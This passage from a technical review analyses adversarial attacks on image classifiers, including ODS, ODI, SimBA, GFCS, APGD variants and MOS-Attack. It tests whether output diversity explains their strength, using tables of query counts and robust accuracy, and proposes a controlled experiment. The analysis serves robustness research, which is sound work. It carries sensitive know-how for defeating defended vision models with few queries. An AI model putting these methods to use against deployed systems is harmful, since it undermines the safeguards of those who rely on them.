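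Yet VGG19 was also the surrogate in the distance measurement, where its ODS directions spread ResNet50's logits much further than noise did. A large gain in output diversity over noise therefore doesn't guarantee a better attack than a well-chosen fixed set of directions. (No one seems to have measured how far DCT directions spread the logits, so they may also do much better than noise.)

The clearest failure came from a mismatch in how the models were trained. The test ran untargeted SimBA, with no limit on perturbation size, against an adversarially trained ResNeXt101.

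| Surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries | Median perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DCT directions) | 89.0% | 2,824 | 6.38 |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 80.0% | 4,337 | 10.15 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet152 | 98.0% | 1,066 | 4.93 |
| Both | 98.0% | 1,304 | 5.62 |

The ordinary surrogate made the attack worse by every measure. Adding a robust surrogate fixed this, even though the attack still took about half of its directions from the ordinary one. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can therefore use a mixed set with a modest number of extra queries.

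Later tests on stronger defences were less encouraging. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that a robust surrogate raised the success of other black-box attacks by up to 6.42%, but the highest success rate against the strongest defence was only 12.5%. Surrogates with a specific defence also made the attacks less effective against ordinary models.

### Is it diversity or a smaller search space?

Besides spreading the outputs, ODS confines the search at any given image to a subspace with at most as many dimensions as the surrogate has classes. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 299×299 inputs, that is at most 1,000 dimensions out of 268,203. The attack may improve simply because it stops wasting queries on directions that have no effect.

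A short calculation, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows when this would help. For a small step of fixed length, the change in the loss is proportional to the cosine between the step and the target's loss gradient. In D dimensions, this cosine is typically 1/√D for random noise. Now suppose that the ODS directions spread evenly over m dimensions, and that these contain a share s of the gradient's squared length. The typical cosine is then √(s/m), so the advantage over noise is

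√(sD/m)

With D = 150,528 and m = 1,000, the advantage of ODS over noise is a factor of about 12 if the surrogate's directions contain the target's whole gradient, and 3.9 if they contain a tenth of its squared length. ODS only matches noise when that share, s, is m/D, or 0.66%.

A random subspace of 1,000 dimensions would contain exactly this share on average, so shrinking the search space helps only if the smaller space contains more of the target's gradient than a random one of the same size would. The results for the surrogates trained on unrelated classes fit this. Each has only 100 classes, so it should confine the search to a tenth as many dimensions as an ordinary ImageNet surrogate, yet these surrogates helped less. Using five of them instead of one enlarges the search space, but it lowered the Boundary Attack's median perturbation from 1.66 to 0.98.

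When the surrogate matches the target perfectly, the advantage of 12 is also the smallest possible ratio between the logit distances of ODS and noise in a linear classifier. The two numbers agree because directions that strongly change the target's output both spread its logits and tend to line up with its loss gradient. Measuring logit distance therefore can't separate the two explanations. A useful test would keep the search space the same and change only the variety of directions within it.

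Tashiro and colleagues came close to such a test when they gave the Boundary Attack targeted directions from the surrogates. As in MultiTargeted, each direction raised the logit of one wrong class and lowered the logit of the true class.

| Median perturbation, untargeted | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 45.07 | 11.46 | 4.30 |
| Targeted directions | 7.65 | 2.20 | 2.01 |
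| ODS directions | 7.57 | 0.98 | 0.57 |

The paper attributes the difference at 10,000 queries to targeted directions spanning a smaller subspace. But if every wrong class can be a target, these directions span 999 dimensions of logit space, compared with 1,000 for ODS. That gap is too small to explain why one attack kept improving while the other nearly stopped.

Targeted directions fill that space differently from ODS directions because they never raise the true-class logit. They are useful for moving away from the true class. But the Boundary Attack starts with an image that is already misclassified and must move along the decision boundary to get closer to the original image, which probably takes a wider choice of directions.

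The result therefore supports both explanations at different stages. After 1,000 queries, perturbations found with either kind of surrogate direction were about six times smaller than those found with noise, and the extra variety of ODS had added almost no benefit. By 10,000 queries, ODS was 3.5 times better than targeted directions. This comparison is an imperfect test of variety because the targeted directions are also biased towards one side of the boundary. Using each targeted direction and its opposite equally often would remove this bias.

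Restricting the search to a subspace can also leave SimBA stuck at a point where no direction in that subspace raises the loss. Tashiro and colleagues suspected that this caused the poor targeted results with unrelated surrogates, and they suggested switching temporarily to random directions whenever progress stops.

### Gradient first, ODS second

The most detailed re-examination is by Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*. They described ODS as sampling from the directions to which the surrogate responds, and argued that attackers underestimate how well a surrogate's ordinary loss gradient works on the target. Their attack, GFCS, tries that gradient first and uses ODS as a fallback:

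1. Compute the gradient of the margin loss on a surrogate, and test a step along it and a step in the opposite direction on the target.
2. If one of them raises the target's loss, keep it and return to step 1.
3. If neither does, try the remaining surrogates in the same way.
4. If they all fail, draw ODS directions until one works, then return to step 1.

The gradient of the margin loss is an ODS direction with fixed weights instead of random ones. GFCS therefore starts with the direction that should be most useful and tries more varied directions only if that one fails.

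The table shows results for untargeted ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. Each cell has the median number of queries and the success rate.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA with ODS, step 0.2 | 117 (99.45%) | 91.5 (99.65%) | 275 (95.10%) |
| SimBA with ODS, step 2.0 | 15 (99.65%) | 11 (99.90%) | 36 (98.50%) |
| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) |
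| GFCS without ODS | – (58.55%) | – (75.90%) | – (38.25%) |

GFCS needed at most half as many queries as the better version of SimBA with ODS. Most of its successful attacks took only a few queries and used ODS rarely or never. So for a typical image, following one well-informed direction took fewer queries than drawing varied ones.

ODS was still essential for the other images. With a single surrogate and no fallback, the attack gets stuck as soon as the surrogate's gradient fails, because the image doesn't change and the gradient stays the same. Four surrogates give the attack more alternatives, and they raised the success rate without ODS to 98.65% on VGG-16, 96.50% on ResNet-50 and 80.20% on Inception-v3. In targeted attacks, more than half of the images needed ODS at some point.

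The source of the fallback directions seems to matter. Lord and colleagues pointed to a similar earlier attack that used random directions in pixel space when the surrogate gradients failed. It performed far worse, which they attributed to the size of that space. This supports the explanation that ODS helped on the images where it mattered most by making the search space smaller.

They also tested whether a fixed set of directions could replace the surrogate's gradients, using the directions that best summarised perturbations collected from many images. SimBA did no better with these than with DCT directions, and GFCS was far more efficient than both. A small search space is evidently most useful when the attack recomputes it at each point from the surrogate's local gradients.

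Two results from Lord and colleagues also weaken the original case for ODS. First, increasing SimBA's step size from 0.2 to 2.0 cut the number of queries about eightfold, more than the switch from DCT to ODS had done in 2020. The 2020 comparison was fair in that both versions used a step of 0.2, but the gain from ODS might have been different with a better step size. Second, Tashiro and colleagues had found that RGF with ODS needed fewer queries than P-RGF, an older attack that guides RGF with a surrogate's loss gradient. Lord and colleagues traced most of this advantage to default parameters. When both attacks used the same parameters, P-RGF had a median of 16 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 33 for RGF with ODS, although RGF with ODS remained slightly ahead on the other two targets.

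GFCS also worked well against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, even though an ordinary surrogate failed against the robust target discussed earlier. Its training used only single-step attacks, and the model was already known to be vulnerable to iterative ones. So ordinary surrogates may fail mainly against targets whose training has changed their gradients more thoroughly.

### Later attacks

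Several later attacks use surrogates without ODS. *BlackboxBench* (2023) ranked P-RGF and MCG as the best score-based attacks that use surrogates. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prior-OPT, a label-only attack that combines the loss gradients of one or more surrogates with ordinary random directions. It weights each direction by how well it is estimated to match the target's gradient, so a poor surrogate has little influence. The random directions keep the search from depending entirely on the surrogates. Prior-OPT outperformed 11 other attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

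One good surrogate gradient can approximate the true gradient better than a large random sample of directions. For a typical ImageNet image, the best combination of 200 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the true gradient. Replacing one of them with a surrogate gradient whose cosine is 0.2 raises the best combination's cosine to about 0.20, nearly all of it from the surrogate.

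Variety can still matter when the attacker has no gradient to start from. *GuidedRay*, the 2026 label-only attack that uses reference images instead of surrogates, tested this on CIFAR-10 with sets of 200 candidate directions built from images of the target class. In the least varied sets, 38% of the directions could reach the target class, compared with 40% in the most varied. But only 73% of the least varied sets contained at least one working direction, compared with 98% of the most varied. Similar directions tended to fail together, much as similar restarts do. Here too, the variety was in the input directions, not the outputs.

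## Is diversity itself the cause of the stronger attacks?

Attacks that aim for more varied outputs are usually somewhat stronger than the attacks they modify. But they also change other things, and any of those could explain the gain. To show that output diversity is the cause, an experiment would have to vary only how much the outputs differ. No published study seems to have done this.

### What each comparison changed

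The best evidence for ODI is a comparison by Tashiro and colleagues that gave PGD from ODI starts and PGD from random starts the same total number of gradient steps, including the steps ODI uses to choose its starts. Extra computation can't explain ODI's gain, but the starting losses might. Suppose the margin losses of twenty random starts average −1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the twenty will typically be near −0.8. If ODI starts have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.6, the best will typically be slightly above zero, which is already a misclassification. The attack would then succeed because of one lucky start, even if all twenty had the same CTC.

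A higher average starting loss is a less likely explanation, because ODI ignores the true label and the first ODI restart was sometimes worse than the first random one. For one image, Tashiro and colleagues found that the losses still varied more with ODI than with random starts after 20 steps, so the runs didn't all end up in the same place. But they measured logit distances on a CIFAR-10 model they had trained themselves, while the main attack results came from Madry and colleagues' model. Their results therefore can't show whether the images with the most varied outputs were the ones that ODI broke.

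The table lists what changed in five comparisons.

| Comparison | Intended change | What else changed | Output diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODI and random starts | Logits at the starting points | Starting losses, pixel distances | Higher with ODI, on a different model |
| Learned and reversed ODI directions | Which logits rise at the start | Probably little | Not measured |
| ReACG and ACG | Distance between search points | Search direction, timing of step-size cuts | More CTCs with ReACG |
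| Hybrid APGD and standard APGD | Loss at the start of the run | Where the first step leads | Not measured |
| Varied and similar directions in *GuidedRay* | Similarity of directions in pixel space | Probably the source images | Not measured |

Liu and colleagues compared learned directions with reversed ones. Reversing them probably changed only the direction of the outputs, not their spread, yet it had a large effect on some defences. Testing the diversity hypothesis would require almost the opposite experiment, in which the spread changes and the direction stays fixed.

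The extra CTCs in ReACG may be a side effect of whatever made the attack stronger. Yamamura and colleagues gave ReACG longer steps, which can help a search leave a local optimum without changing its CTC.

### Ten settings of ODI

If output diversity makes an attack stronger, more diversity should lower robust accuracy further, at least up to a point. Tashiro and colleagues came closest to testing this when they varied ODI's settings on their own CIFAR-10 model. They used 2 to 16 ODI steps with step sizes from ε/8 to ε, and ran each of ten combinations five times, with 20 restarts per run.

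Average robust accuracy was between 44.42% and 44.47% for all ten settings. This difference of about five images in 10,000 is roughly what chance would produce, judging by how much the five repeats of each setting varied. The experiment was meant to check that ODI doesn't need careful tuning, and it did. But Tashiro and colleagues didn't report the logit distance for each setting, so the similar accuracies have two possible explanations.

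One possible explanation is that the benefit of diversity levels off early. Going from random starts to standard ODI raised the average logit distance by about 6 and lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points. That is roughly 0.27 points per unit of distance, though the two figures come from different models. At that rate, one more unit of distance would have lowered accuracy by about five times the whole range seen across the settings. So if some settings produced much more varied outputs, the extra variety had almost no effect. This could happen if twenty standard ODI starts already lead toward nearly every reachable class.

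The other explanation is that the settings barely changed the diversity. Tashiro and colleagues left out any combination whose steps added up to less than 2ε, the full width of the ball. If the classifier were linear, all ten remaining combinations would push each pixel to the same edge as one another for a given set of random weights, so they would produce identical starting points. Adversarially trained networks tend to be fairly linear inside the ball, which makes this explanation plausible.

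Reporting the logit distances would show which explanation is right. Testing weaker versions of ODI, whose steps add up to much less than 2ε, would also help. Their logit distances should lie between 0.38, the value for random starts, and 6.41, the value for standard ODI. Any effect of diversity should be easiest to see in that range.

### Gains from a different loss

Changing the loss can also strengthen an attack, without any attempt to vary the outputs. Al-Najjar and Jelasity kept APGD the same except for when it uses each loss. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for the gradient computed before APGD's main loop, then the DLR loss for the rest of the run.

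This change is larger than it looks because APGD's first step has a size of 2ε. In an ℓ∞ attack, that step moves the search to a corner of the ball determined by the signs of the first gradient. Variant A in effect starts the search from a different corner.

The toy cat classifier shows why this can matter. At the original picture, the gradients of the margin and DLR losses both point toward brighter pixels, which lead to the dead end. Cross-entropy raises every wrong-class logit in proportion to that class's probability, so fox influences the gradient as well as dog. The gradient is about (−0.11, −0.80), so the first step darkens both pixels and finds the fox error.

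A second version, Variant A+, adds a short phase before the ordinary DLR steps. It moves the search away from the class t with the tenth-highest logit, which on CIFAR-10 is the lowest, by maximising

(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

This is the targeted DLR loss with its sign reversed. The phase ends once the tenth-ranked class stays the same between steps on many more images than before. While the classifier is still correct, the formula rewards lowering the true-class logit and the tenth-highest logit, and raising the third- and fourth-highest. The CTC has the second-highest logit, which doesn't appear in the formula. The phase may therefore help other wrong classes overtake the CTC.

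The table shows the results on one CIFAR-10 model, with a single run of 100 steps for each attack.

| Loss for the first gradient | Loss for the main search | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 70.28% |
| DLR | Cross-entropy | 69.55% |
| DLR | DLR | 68.23% |
| Cross-entropy | DLR | 67.67% |
| Cross-entropy, then the added phase | DLR | 67.44% |

Targeted APGD left 67.29% but took about seven times as long as any of these. Across the study's 12 models, Variant A+ closed 68% to 99% of the gap between untargeted APGD with DLR and targeted APGD.

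Al-Najjar and Jelasity concluded that cross-entropy is the better loss to start with, because using DLR first and cross-entropy second gave a weaker attack than Variant A. But that comparison also changes the loss used in the main search. With either loss in the main search, starting with the other loss worked better than starting with the same one on all eight models for which they tested the four combinations. The benefit may therefore come from using two different losses, which is a kind of variety, rather than from any special advantage of starting with cross-entropy.

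Four of these models also appear in the ReACG experiments. With the same number of steps, variant A+ reduced robust accuracy by 0.26 to 0.44 points more than the better of ReACG's two versions. No one seems to have run the two attacks side by side, but the papers' figures for APGD with DLR agree to within 0.1 points on these models, so the comparison is probably fair. Changing the loss at the start of the run therefore seems to have strengthened the attack more than ReACG's longer steps and more varied CTCs did.

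This offers a rival explanation for stronger attacks, that a better early direction is enough. It doesn't refute the diversity hypothesis, because Al-Najjar and Jelasity didn't measure logit distances or count CTCs, and their hybrids may also have made the outputs more varied.

### Eight losses at once

*MOS-Attack* uses variety more directly. It optimises eight losses together over K perturbed copies of the same image. For each loss, the attack takes the copy with the highest value. It then tries to raise the lowest of these eight values, so that no loss lags far behind. To make this objective smooth enough for gradient steps, it maximises

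g = −μ log Σᵢ ( Σₖ exp(fᵢ(δₖ)/μ) )⁻¹

where fᵢ(δₖ) is the value of loss i for perturbation k, and μ controls the amount of smoothing.

Varied search points do not appear to be the main source of the attack's strength, because adding copies helped little. Going from one copy to eight lowered robust accuracy by only 0.13 to 0.42 points on the 12 CIFAR-10 models in the study. The losses also rarely conflicted, and 61.3% of the most useful copies on CIFAR-10 did well on all eight losses at once. With five copies, the attack was within 0.2 points of eight separate APGD attacks, one for each loss, on all 17 models.

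The choice of losses mattered much more than the number of copies. The table shows robust accuracy, converted from success rates, for one large CIFAR-10 model.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy, one run | 68.57% |
| Three standard losses together, one copy | 68.81% |
| ACG with the margin loss, five restarts | 67.46% |
| All eight losses together, one copy | 66.67% |
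| Three selected losses together, one copy | 66.49% |
| Best of 40 APGD runs, five with each loss | 66.18% |

The three standard losses were cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. Together they did slightly worse than cross-entropy alone, both here and on the other three models in this test. The three selected losses came from an earlier automatic search for new loss functions, and they did about as well as all eight. Using several losses is therefore no guarantee of a stronger attack. (ACG had 100 steps per run, while the APGD and multi-loss attacks had 50.)

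The hybrid APGD attacks, where mixing cross-entropy and DLR helped, use the losses one after the other, so each gradient comes from a single loss. *MOS-Attack* has to optimize all of its losses at every step, so the weak result for the standard losses doesn't necessarily conflict with the hybrid results. Neither study measured output diversity, so their results can't show whether the hybrids worked better because their outputs varied more.

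### The closest test so far

The experiment on candidate directions in *GuidedRay* comes closest to isolating diversity. Over 100 trials with 200 directions each, the researchers compared groups with low, medium and high diversity, based on how many pixel signs differed from those of an initial direction. They measured similarity by the average cosine between pairs of directions.

| Variety | Average cosine | Directions that worked | Sets with at least one that worked | Equivalent independent directions |
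|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 38.1% | 73% | 2.7 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 39.4% | 92% | 5.0 |
| High | 0.32 | 40.3% | 98% | 7.6 |

The last column, an added calculation, gives the number n of independent directions, each working with probability p, for which 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ equals the success rate of the sets. By this measure, 200 very similar directions were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones, and the most varied sets were equivalent to nearly three times as many as the least varied. These numbers are rough, especially for the most varied sets, only two of which failed. The calculation also assumes that every trial was equally hard. If a few trials had target classes that were very difficult to reach, the true numbers would be higher.

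The diversity hypothesis predicts this pattern for restarts, and with three levels of variety, it is also a dose-response result. But the groups probably differed in more than variety. The researchers made candidates by adding noise to an image of the target class, mixing it with another image of that class, or replacing it with one. The most varied sets probably relied more on these other images, and so had more information about the target class.

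The test's findings also don't transfer directly to attacks like PGD. A direction counted as successful if it reached the target class at any distance up to the full range of pixel values, not only within a small ball. The classifier was also undefended, and the directions were varied in pixel space.

*Batch-in-Batch* (2024), which proposes an adversarial training method, includes a less direct test. It runs the same two attacks from uniformly random starting perturbations and from more evenly spread ones, which keeps the attack fixed, as a causal test should. But it reports the variation in the resulting losses rather than the attacks' success rates, and it too spreads the starting perturbations in pixel space.

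### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would need sets of starting points that differ in the spread of their outputs but match in everything else that could affect the attack. An attacker with white-box access could build them as follows:

1. For each test image, generate a large pool of candidate starts, for example with ODS directions of many different lengths.
2. Keep only candidates that the classifier still labels correctly, that have nearly the same margin loss, and that are about equally far from the original image.
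3. Normalise the logits by subtracting their mean and dividing by the model's typical gap between the two highest logits.
4. From the remaining candidates, choose some sets of ten with similar logits and others with very different logits. Match the sets on the average pixel distance between starts, and use each candidate equally often in both kinds of set.
5. Run the same attack from every start, with the same loss, step sizes and number of steps.
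6. For each image, record the share of single runs that succeed and the share of sets with at least one success.

Step 4 makes the share of successful single runs the same for both kinds of set, so any difference between the sets must come from how the starts combine. If the varied sets succeed more often, diversity helps by making restarts less likely to fail together. If they don't, ODI's advantage probably comes from its starting losses or from the particular directions it uses.

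The toy classifier shows what a positive result would look like. Brightening both pixels by 0.05 gives a margin loss of −0.5 with dog as the CTC, and darkening both by about 0.046 gives the same loss with fox as the CTC. PGD reaches the dead end from the first point and the fox error from the second. If half of the uniform sets use only starts like the first and the other half use only starts like the second, half of the uniform sets fail. A set that contains both kinds always succeeds, even though single runs succeed half the time in either case.

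Real images would give a less clear result. The comparison should focus on images that some runs break and others don't, because the choice of starting points can affect the outcome only for those images. It should also include several models, since the gain from ODI varies a lot between defences.

The same pool could be used to test which measure of output diversity is useful. Some sets would have large distances between their logits but the same CTC at every start, and others would have similarly large distances but several CTCs. If only the second kind improved the attack, reaching different wrong classes would matter more than spreading the logits in general.

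Testing the effect of diversity within a single run requires a different design. One attack could aim at dog throughout its first run and at fox throughout its second, while another switches from dog to fox halfway through each run. Both would spend the same number of steps on each class. They might still move different distances at each step, since a pixel at the edge of the ball can't move outward, so the comparison should use pairs of runs that covered similar distances.
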